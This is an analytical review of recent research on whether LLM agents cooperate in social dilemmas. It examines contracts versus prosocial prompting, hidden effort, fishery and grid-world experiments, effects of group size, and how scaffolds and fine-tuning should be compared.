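In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) accept that good rules are necessary but argue that they are not sufficient, because rules can only be applied to what can be detected, and some of what matters will always go undetected. Zhijing Jin is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is not between rival camps.

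### A contract that pays for wasted help

An invented example shows the problem. One agent can help another, and two cases are equally likely. Only the helper sees which one holds.

| Case | Cost to the helper | Benefit to the other agent | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful help | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Wasteful help | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The best policy is to help only when help is useful, which gains the pair 0.75 on average. A selfish helper never helps for free. If a contract pays it 2 for helping, it gains 0.5 from useful help and 1 from wasteful help, so it helps in both cases. The pair's average gain is then (1.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.5.

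No other payment for the act of helping does better, because the helper needs at least 1.5 to give useful help, and any payment that large more than covers the cost of wasteful help. Asking the helper whether its help would be useful or wasteful doesn't work either, because it will give whichever answer pays more.

Now suppose the helper gives the other agent's payoff weight w and its own weight 1. Under the same contract, it values wasteful help at 1 + w(0.5 − 2) = 1 − 1.5w, which is negative when w is above 2/3. It values useful help at 0.5 + w, which is always positive. A helper with w above 2/3 therefore gives only useful help, and the pair gets the full 0.75.

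The contract makes some helpers choose worse. A helper with a weight of 0.6 would make the right choice in both cases without payment, but the payment of 2 leads it to help when help is wasteful. A payment of 1 works much better, because any weight above 1/4 is then enough. Modest concern for others can therefore be enough when combined with a modest payment, even if neither would be enough alone.

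Purely selfish agents can also solve the problem if the benefit of helping is observable. Suppose the contract pays the helper 60% of whatever the other agent gains. The helper then receives 1.8 for useful help and 0.3 for wasteful help, so a selfish helper gives only useful help. The case for prosocial agents therefore depends on how much can be verified under a contract.

### The theorem and its assumption

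Huang and colleagues describe the world as a set of possible states, grouped into cells. A contract can set a different rule for each cell but must apply the same rule to every state within a cell. The useful and wasteful cases above form one cell.

The theorem assumes a property called strict incontractibility. It requires that, under every mechanism available to the designer, there are some states, with more than zero probability, in which no outcome with the highest total payoff is an equilibrium. In those states, at least one selfish player would gain by moving away from such an outcome.

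Given that assumption, every available mechanism has a positive expected loss:

average of (best possible total − total in the best selfish equilibrium) > 0.

The proof is short. In the problem states, every equilibrium falls short of the best total. In all other states, an equilibrium can match the best total but never exceed it. A loss that is sometimes positive and never negative has a positive average. Huang and colleagues also give a minimum size for the loss:

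loss ≥ (probability of the least likely state) × (smallest loss from any wrong outcome).

In the helping example this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, exactly the difference between 0.75 and the 0.5 that the best contract achieves.

The assumption is close to the conclusion itself, so nearly all of the difficulty is in justifying it. Huang and colleagues give two conditions that guarantee it in a strict dilemma, where a player always does better by defecting. The verifiable record must look the same whether a player cooperates or defects, and the temptation to defect must exceed the largest reward or penalty the mechanism can impose. Both conditions are common in ordinary business. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails when contracts can cover everything relevant, or when payments are unlimited and can depend on the right outcome.

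The abstract is less careful, using an adjective instead of stating the assumption. According to the May version, "no realistic mechanism" can eliminate the loss, and the version listed for ICML 2026 has "no common mechanism".

Economists have argued about this for decades. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole pointed out in 1999 that people who can forecast their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate may not need to describe every future event. They can instead write the contract in terms of payoffs, much like the 60% rule. Other economists doubt that real parties can make such commitments or handle the complexity.

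Prosocial agents can close the gap in theory. Huang and colleagues give each agent the goal

own payoff + λ × everyone's total payoff,

and show that for a large enough λ (lambda) the best outcome becomes an equilibrium. The weight of 2/3 in the helping example corresponds to λ = 2. This result has a condition of its own, that the agents know enough to identify the best outcome. If the helper couldn't tell useful help from wasteful help, caring more about the other agent would not tell it when to decline.

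### Hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested the theory with prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts written as business decisions, such as whether two rival AI companies enforce safeguards against fraud. Two copies of a model played each game once. In the harder version, each player also chose high or low effort, and no contract could mention effort or depend on it. The total payoff was always highest when both players cooperated with high effort.

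Some pairs had no contract. Others negotiated one in plain language, on the understanding that nobody would enforce it. A third group negotiated the same way, but a separate model turned the agreement into code that could fine players, transfer points or override a move. The code could not change a player's effort.

The researchers created prosocial agents by prompting them to maximise the group's payoff, and selfish agents by prompting them to maximise their own. A third set had neither instruction. The table shows how often pairs reached the best outcome in the harder version, averaged over GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Google's Gemma 4 31B.

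| Game and contract | Selfish | No instruction | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, none | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
| Stag hunt, none | 15.1% | 28.1% | 100.0% |
| Stag hunt, unenforced | 16.7% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Stag hunt, enforced | 32.1% | 82.4% | 97.7% |

With enforced contracts and a hidden effort choice, prosocial pairs reached the best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma about 60 percentage points more often than selfish pairs. Without the hidden choice, the difference was only 16 points, which could be due to chance. The theory predicts this pattern. The selfish agents mostly obeyed their contracts, choosing the cooperative option 82% of the time, but they held back on effort, which the contracts couldn't enforce because it was hidden.

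However, this measure treats a near miss as a complete failure. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth 12 each and mutual defection 0, before the cost of effort. If a contract forces both players to cooperate, Huang and colleagues' formula leaves them with this choice:

| | B makes high effort | B makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes high effort** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
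| **A makes low effort** | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

With a contract, two selfish players can settle into an equilibrium where one works and the other slacks, for a total of 19 points out of a possible 20. Without one, both would defect and lose 2 points each. The contract could therefore recover 23 of the 24 points lost to defection and still score zero on the researchers' measure. The loss is smaller in actual earnings than in the table of success rates. Selfish pairs with enforced contracts earned 63% as much as prosocial pairs without contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87% as much in the stag hunt.

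The near-perfect prosocial scores are not very informative, because the prompt removes the dilemma and a model only has to find the largest total payoff. A trained preference may not work as well, since moral fine-tuning has had mixed results.

The agents with no instruction rarely reached the best outcome without a contract, but with an unenforced agreement they did so about nine times in ten. They made the high effort even though the agreement couldn't mention it. This may partly be obedience, because the published example of the prompt tells the agent to honour its commitment. Agents with the selfish instruction, except GPT-5.4 mini, mostly ignored their unenforced agreements in the prisoner's dilemma.

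Huang and colleagues estimated λ for each model from uninstructed play without contracts or hidden effort, and found it was close to zero for every model except GPT-4o. They conclude that most released models would not close the gap unaided. That may be right when no agreement exists, but their table shows the same models closing most of the gap after signing one. The conclusion that agents "must be built to be intrinsically prosocial" is therefore too strong. A model that keeps agreements when not told to be selfish may be enough in many cases.

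### Laws for a fishery

The researchers also added contracts to the GovSim fishery, which let the five agents pass a rule by majority vote each month. In half the runs the fish doubled every month as usual, and in the other half their growth varied unpredictably, so no fixed rule could be right every time.

Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the group's total catch by about 120 tons and made the lake last about four months longer. When growth is steady, a group that fishes sustainably all year catches 600 tons. Unenforced agreements raised the catch by about 30 tons. Enforced agreements reduced it by 28 tons when growth was steady and made no clear difference when growth varied.

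Incomplete contracts can't explain that reduction, because a perfect rule was easy to write when growth was steady: each agent may take ten tons from a full lake. The agents wrote bad laws instead, such as one GPT-4o group's limit of 1.5 tons each per month until the stock recovered to 75 tons. Groups renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which their law was demonstrably inefficient. Making the agents prosocial didn't always help. In one set of five runs with enforced laws, three groups of prosocial GPT-4o agents ended up catching about one ton per agent.

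Agents showed similar weaknesses in other recent tests of negotiation. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language model agents negotiated contracts worth less than those of a simple program that makes concessions, and they left out contingencies they could easily have written down. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that self-interested agents bargained poorly when their positions were unequal. At least when agents write the rules themselves, better rules therefore require agents that are better at negotiating and drafting, which is a separate matter from morality.

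### Who would deploy a prosocial agent?

Huang and colleagues prove that in a strict dilemma, every player earns more when all cooperate than when all defect. The result doesn't show that any one user should deploy a prosocial agent, because it compares two cases in which everyone makes the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a player who cooperates against a defector earns 0 and would have earned 1 by defecting.

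Even in the helping example, the wrong person bears the loss. With a payment of 2, a selfish helper earns 0.75 on average and the other agent loses 0.25. A prosocial helper earns 0.25 and the other agent gains 0.5. The pair does better with the prosocial helper, but that helper's owner earns 0.5 less.

The owner's incentive changes if the other side can check what kind of agent it faces. The other agent has no reason to pay a selfish helper more than 1.75 per act, the average benefit of being helped every time. At that price, the helper earns 0.5 and the other agent breaks even. A helper known to weight both payoffs equally can charge 2.75 because it will help only when help is useful. It then earns 0.625 and the other agent earns 0.125, so both do better than with a selfish helper paid 1.75. A selfish helper might accept as little as 1.5, but the pair would still have only 0.5 to share,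 compared with 0.75 when the helper weights both payoffs equally.

Selection also becomes survivable if agents can recognise one another. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, let a be the chance that a cooperator meets another cooperator, and b the chance that a defector meets one. Cooperators average 2a points and defectors 1 + 2b, so cooperators earn more only when

a − b > 1/2.

If partners meet at random, a and b are equal and cooperators always score one point less than defectors. Verification must make cooperators at least 50 percentage points more likely than defectors to find a cooperative partner.

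Huang and colleagues agree that a single defector can make a whole group of their prosocial agents collapse and still come out ahead of the others. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code before working together. But their agents are made prosocial by a line in a prompt, which is easy to inspect and also easy to replace afterward. Agents trained to punish exploitation depend less on such checks, though they are also less generous.

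It is less certain how many users would choose a selfish agent than Tewolde and colleagues' argument suggests. *AI Mediators* (2026) takes it as typical that developers build an agent to maximise its owner's payoff, but people don't always want that. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) describes earlier experiments in which people who programmed an agent in advance thought more about long-term consequences and cooperated more. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, explains delegation as a form of commitment, because the person can't change course in anger halfway through. It also cites work in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating.

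Competition between companies probably favours selfish agents more strongly than these experiments do. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli notes that there are strong commercial incentives for some agent properties and limited prospects for regulating them. She suggests that the practical question may be how to reduce the risks once agents with those properties are in use.

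### When a contract can bind

The high scores for contracts in CoopEval came from favourable conditions. The contract had access to every move, and payments happened automatically once the players had signed. Tewolde and colleagues point out that transfers are often impossible, for example when what is at stake is worth much less to anyone else. They also cite a proof that one-sided promises of payment can't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which is why their contracts required every player to sign.

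How well contracts work also depends on who can propose them. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) studied agents that learn by trial and error, and its good results depend on a single agent making the proposals. When several agents can propose contracts, an equilibrium may be bad for the group. Contracts can also be unfair, and limiting transfers between agents to address this may reduce the group's total reward.

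Expecting enforcement can change behaviour even before anyone is punished. Huang and colleagues gave Grok 4.1 Fast the same fixed contract in two conditions, saying in one that it would be enforced and in the other that it would not. In the simple games, the agents broke it in 4% of cases when they expected enforcement and 27% when they didn't. In the fishery, the rates were 51% and 85%. The fishery contract allowed only three tons each, far below the sustainable ten, so many of those violations may have been harmless. The researchers tested only one model, but the agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* also broke contracts when it suited them. That paper likewise concludes that agents will need real institutional incentives to comply.

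Somebody also has to provide those institutions. A marketplace operator may have better reasons than a single user to pay for enforcement, because it benefits when all its customers do well. But it may also benefit from helping sellers collude. Tewolde lists collusion and the exploitation of weaker agents among the risks still to test.

Repeated interaction requires no court or signed agreement, and it can sometimes deter behavior that a contract can't. In the effort example, a player who works hard and receives 7 instead of 10 can tell that its partner slacked, even if it can't prove it to anyone else. If the two will meet again, the player can respond by working less or refusing to cooperate. This only helps if the agent notices the shortfall and is willing to act on it.

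## How far a result carries over to other games, partners and agents

Anyone who chooses an agent by its test score assumes that the score will hold in a different game, with different partners, in a larger group, or after the model is put into another scaffold or trained further. Recent studies have tested all four assumptions, and each one fails for at least some models.

### Another game

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two grid worlds whose rules change from one episode to the next. In OpenCleanup, agents score by eating apples, which grow only while a shared river is clean. Cleaning takes time and benefits everyone, so this is a public goods game. To clean, an agent has to discover which pairs of tools remove each kind of waste and in what order to pick them up. There are about 58 million possible sets of rules. OpenHarvest is a common-pool resource game in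 which an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. Hidden rules determine how much an apple of each colour and stage of ripeness is worth and how quickly it regrows.

Guo and colleagues tested eight recent models on three sets of hidden rules per game. Five copies of a model play five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules. They can't talk or see one another's scores, but each carries its discoveries and a short list of lessons into the next trial.

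In the first two trials of OpenCleanup, agents learned nearly all the tool rules they would ever learn, and almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first. Cooperation then tended to decline. In teams running GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, total cleaning and earnings fell in later trials. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Teams running Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning.

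Every team in OpenHarvest stripped the orchard before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5 kept it alive longest and earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and 8.3 to 9.3 for the other six models. By the last trial Claude had learned 76% of the payoffs and GPT-6 Sol 78%, so knowledge of the rules doesn't explain Claude's lead. But Claude ate 72% of its apples at their most valuable stage, compared with 52% for GPT-6 Sol.

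Claude came first in both games, but the other models' results did not carry over well from one game to the other. Gemma kept the river clean but earned the least in the orchard, while GPT-6 Sol came second in the orchard but increasingly neglected the river. Three sets of rules per game is a small sample, and the gaps between the weaker models are small. The prompts also explained the basic problem in each game, for example that a patch eaten bare never recovers, so the agents had to cope with new rules but didn't have to recognise a new kind of dilemma.

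An even smaller change can be revealing. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, kept the rules fixed and varied one number. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units, so a group that just reaches it leaves each player with 20 for certain. A group that contributes nothing leaves each player with an average of 40(1 − p). Contributing is better for the group only when

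20 > 40(1 − p), which means p > 1/2.

The researchers ran five models in self-play at 11 levels of risk from 0 to 1, with ten games at each level. A group that always made the better choice would average 25.5 units per player.

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target, all risks | Average payoff, all risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
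| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

All the models except Grok contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Gemini's play would look optimal in a benchmark that tested only a 90% risk. At 10%, the same play earns 20 units, while contributing nothing would earn 36 on average. Strong risk aversion might justify contributing at 10%, but nothing justifies it at zero risk, where there is no loss to prevent. In the original human experiment, half of the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

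When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified correctly which choice paid more on average at each risk they were asked about, but their contributions hardly changed as the risk changed. Their answers about payoffs would therefore have been a poor guide to how they played.

### Other partners

Huynh and colleagues also had each model play with five scripted partners, who always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4 or copied the group's average. The models made the most profitable sequence of moves in 186 of 1,000 games. In all 186, the best play was to contribute the equal share, which most of the models tended to do anyway.

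That count is a little strict, since an agent may reasonably contribute for a few rounds while it learns about its partners. Contributions made after the target was out of reach are better evidence, because they could not change the outcome. With partners who gave nothing, Qwen wasted about 12 units per game in this way and Grok about 11, while the other three models wasted almost nothing. The prompt listed past contributions without a running total, so poor arithmetic may account for some of the waste.

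Real partners caused a different problem. Six copies of Gemini reached the target in every game, but when a copy of Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributes 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, for a total of 18. If the other five players give exactly 20 each, the group raises 118, two units short of the target. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 could still reach the target with the same partner because they contributed slightly more than they needed to, a surplus that looks inefficient in self-play.

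Guo and colleagues also ran a mixed test with one agent from each of five models. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own. However, Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained most. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow and wrote in one of its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others." The orchard died as quickly as with teams of the weaker models.

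Claude's two responses may both be sensible, given the different incentives in the two games. Guo and colleagues measured these incentives by telling some GPT-6 Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator earned more than an agent in a group where everyone defected, because there are no apples unless someone cleans the river. In OpenHarvest, an agent earned more by defecting, however many others cooperated. A model that follows its incentives might therefore clean the river even when others free-ride, but stop saving apples in OpenHarvest when others eat them. Claude had already shown signs of giving up on the orchard when it played with copies of itself. From the third trial on, almost all the copies noted that saving apples didn't benefit them because others ate them first, and the orchard died sooner than in the second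 trial.

### Larger groups

Calling a model in every round for hundreds of agents is expensive, so in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write each strategy once, in plain language, and then translate it into code. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group ("Collective") and half for one that served the agent ("Selfish"), using four synonyms for each. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini produced 9,216 strategies for three games, which the researchers ran in groups of up to 256.

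In a common-pool game, groups using only Claude's or GPT's Collective strategies did well at every size. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, even when many were Selfish, but in groups of 64 its Collective strategies achieved only half of the possible improvement over the worst outcome. Testing only groups of four would not have revealed this weaker result.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of others who earned more. The table shows the group's total earnings after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%).

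| Game | Earnings, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups help cooperators because chance sometimes puts them together. If half of all users are Collective, a Collective agent in a group of four has a one-in-eight chance that its three partners are Collective too. Such groups do well, and others copy them. In a group of 64, an agent's partners are practically never all Collective.

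The larger groups also face a harder dilemma. In the public goods game, each contributed point doubles and the group splits the result equally. A contributor gets back half a point in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so the contributor's net loss per point rises from 0.5 to 0.97. The fall from 65% to 4% therefore combines the effect of group size with the effect of a stronger incentive not to contribute. Raising the multiplier along with the group size would separate the two effects.

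The result is also limited because the strategies were written in advance as code. A written strategy is easy to inspect, and the model can't misread the history halfway through a game. But the code can't be revised during a game if play takes a course that its author didn't foresee, and a model that decides afresh each round might act differently. The overall cooperation rate calculated from the code can also mislead. Willis and colleagues calculated how often each strategy cooperates across all possible histories of a seven-round game, and three-quarters of those histories lead into the final round, so the rate mostly reflects what the strategies do in that round. In the public goods game, Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated far more than the other models' in every round except the last, yet their overall rate was 14%, compared with 8% for Claude's and 9% for GPT's.

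More agents do not always make outcomes worse. Huynh and colleagues modelled a similar copying process but kept six players in each game. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed least. At 90% risk, the selected groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. With a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Within one group, agents who contribute less earn more, but in a larger population agents can also copy members of more successful groups. Anyone making a claim about scale therefore has to specify whether each game has more players or the players come from a larger population.

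A realistic group average may also come from unrealistic individuals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) used LLM agents to repeat an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Of nine open-weight models, a version of Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the main analysis used it. On a grid of 625 players, people cooperated 37% of the time and the model 29%, and both rates declined early and then levelled off.

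Although the averages matched, individual agents and people were less alike. People's cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for the agents. On the same grid, people and agents who had just defected tended to respond in opposite ways to their neighbours' cooperation. The matching average would therefore not help predict the result if neighbours became more cooperative. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made some of the patterns more human, but it did not correct how the remaining agents responded to their neighbours.

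### The same model in another agent

The effect of the persona format change that cut GPT-5.2's cooperation depended on the partner. Ye and colleagues found that the effect was also larger in self-play than against fixed opponents for Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 46 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (by 29 points). For DeepSeek V3.2, it was 9 points smaller in self-play. Even a careful measurement of what a scaffold adds may therefore hold for only one set of partners.

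A goal stated in the prompt can change how cooperative a model appears and how much it responds to risk. Huynh and colleagues first removed the moral language from their prompt, which made little difference to most models at zero risk. They then added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution fell from 18.0 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. Grok barely changed, but GPT-5.6 Luna, which had given about 20 units at both 10% and 90% risk, now gave 7.7 at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

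Different parts of a scaffold matter in different experiments. *NetworkGames* (2025) gave agents personalities and placed them in networks, where cooperation fell from about 45% to 25% when the researchers removed information about how an agent's neighbours behaved. Removing the history between two players made almost no difference, but the amount of history had a large effect on some of the models that Liu and colleagues tested.

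A result for one model may also fail to carry over to a version with changed weights. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested two "abliterated" versions of Llama 3.1, which other developers had modified to alter their alignment. The modified versions cooperated at different rates over time from the originals, although the game and the prompts were the same.

### What low and high scores can establish

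A developer may be able to build a higher-scoring agent from a model that scores low on its own. Qwen's groups reached the target in only 2% of games, but every failed group would have succeeded if its members had repeated their previous move in the last round. A scaffold could correct this mistake with a line of code, without making the model any more cooperative. Below 50% risk, the better fix would be to contribute nothing.

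A model's score without a scaffold or further training is closer to a lower limit on the best agent that developers could build, because they can always leave the model as it is. Tewolde and colleagues report that modern models defect throughout their unmodified dilemmas, but this result applies to those models with one prompt and a selfish goal. It doesn't measure how well a scaffold or further training could make them cooperate.

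A high score for a fine-tuned agent shows only that someone can build such an agent, at least for the games and partners in the test. Most people use the released model, which doesn't change when researchers fine-tune a copy. Piche and colleagues trained the same small models to be greedy with one update rule and to reciprocate with another, so neither result describes the models that people download. A few well-trained agents also may not improve a mixed population much, as Claude's failure to save the orchard suggests.

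### A fair comparison

To find out whether building an agent for cooperation helps, researchers need to start from one model and make four agents:

| | No scaffold | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| **Original weights** | A | B |
| **Fine-tuned** | C | D |

All four should have the same stated goal and the same code for reading their answers. The scaffold adds B − A to the original model's score, and fine-tuning alone adds C − A. The difference

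(D − C) − (B − A)

shows whether the scaffold still helps after training. Suppose A scores 20, B 45, C 50 and D 55. The scaffold adds 25 points to the original model but only 5 to the fine-tuned one, probably because both correct the same weakness. A developer could then choose the cheaper of the two. If D scored 85, the scaffold would add 35 points after training, and it would be worth having both.

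One complication with D is that a model trained on short prompts may handle a long scaffold badly simply because the text is unfamiliar. The researchers should therefore also train a version with the scaffold in place and report the results for both versions.

A scaffold that calls the model five times per move should be compared with a bare model that has the same number of calls or words to reason with. Training happens only once, so its compute should be counted separately. If training uses as much compute as a million calls and the scaffold adds four calls to every move, the scaffold will have used more extra compute than training after 250,000 moves. C and D have also practised the game, so another control should get the same amount of training without the feature that is meant to produce cooperation.

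The final test should include new payoffs, new rules and at least one kind of dilemma that nobody used in design or training. It should also include cases where the generous move helps no one, such as Huynh and colleagues' zero-risk game, because otherwise an agent that always cooperates will look as good as one that understands the situation. The test should pair the agent with other models as well as fixed strategies, in both small and large groups.

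The researchers should train a separate opponent to exploit each of the four agents, using the same training budget each time. If a steady cooperator earns 2 points a round from an agent and the trained opponent learns to earn 2.6, the agent's measured exploitability is 0.6 points a round. The researchers should also report how much the agent itself loses.

A training method needs to be tested over several runs, because thousands of games played by one fine-tuned agent are evidence about only one run. In each of Piche and colleagues' two splitting games, a quarter of the runs failed. At that rate, a researcher would have a 42% chance of seeing no failures in three runs and a 10% chance in eight.

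Existing studies each cover some of this:

| Study | Scaffold crossed with fine-tuning | Games outside design or training | Partners other than copies | Trained attacker | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | No, scaffolds only | New scenarios of familiar types | Yes | No | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Memory length, with and without an adapter | Three | Not for the adapter | No | One adapter |
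| Lu and colleagues | Two prompts, in the market only | Three | Yes | No | One per preference |
| Piche and colleagues | No, tested separately | None | Yes | Yes | Eight in each splitting game |

The contest also capped computation, though it lacked a bare model for comparison. Studies of scaffolds alone often leave out more. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested agents with a planner and an evaluator in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its stated limitations include the use of a single game, the lack of fine-tuning and too little time to test the scaffold's structure extensively.

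No study appears to have tested a scaffold built for cooperation and fine-tuning, separately and together, in a social dilemma. The closest attempt outside this field is *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), which uses Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. It compares prompts that ask models, without further training, for explicit beliefs about other players, a plan to influence them, both, or neither. Asking for both raised every model's win rate. The researchers then trained the two skills jointly. But in Werewolf one side wins when the other loses, so the results concern competitive skill more than cooperation.

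The two partial crossings in social dilemmas provide only weak evidence about whether a scaffold's effect carries over to a fine-tuned model. Liu and colleagues' adapter raised cooperation in all four games when agents could see 80 past rounds, but they intended it to test why cooperation fails, not as a practical remedy. In Lu and colleagues' market, switching from the long-run profit prompt to the undercutting prompt lowered prices by 0.31 when both agents were untuned and by 0.20 when both were moral agents. Fine-tuning may have made the model less responsive to its prompt, but with at most three runs per pairing, the difference could be due to chance. If the effect is real, a scaffold that works well on a released model may do less for a fine-tuned one.
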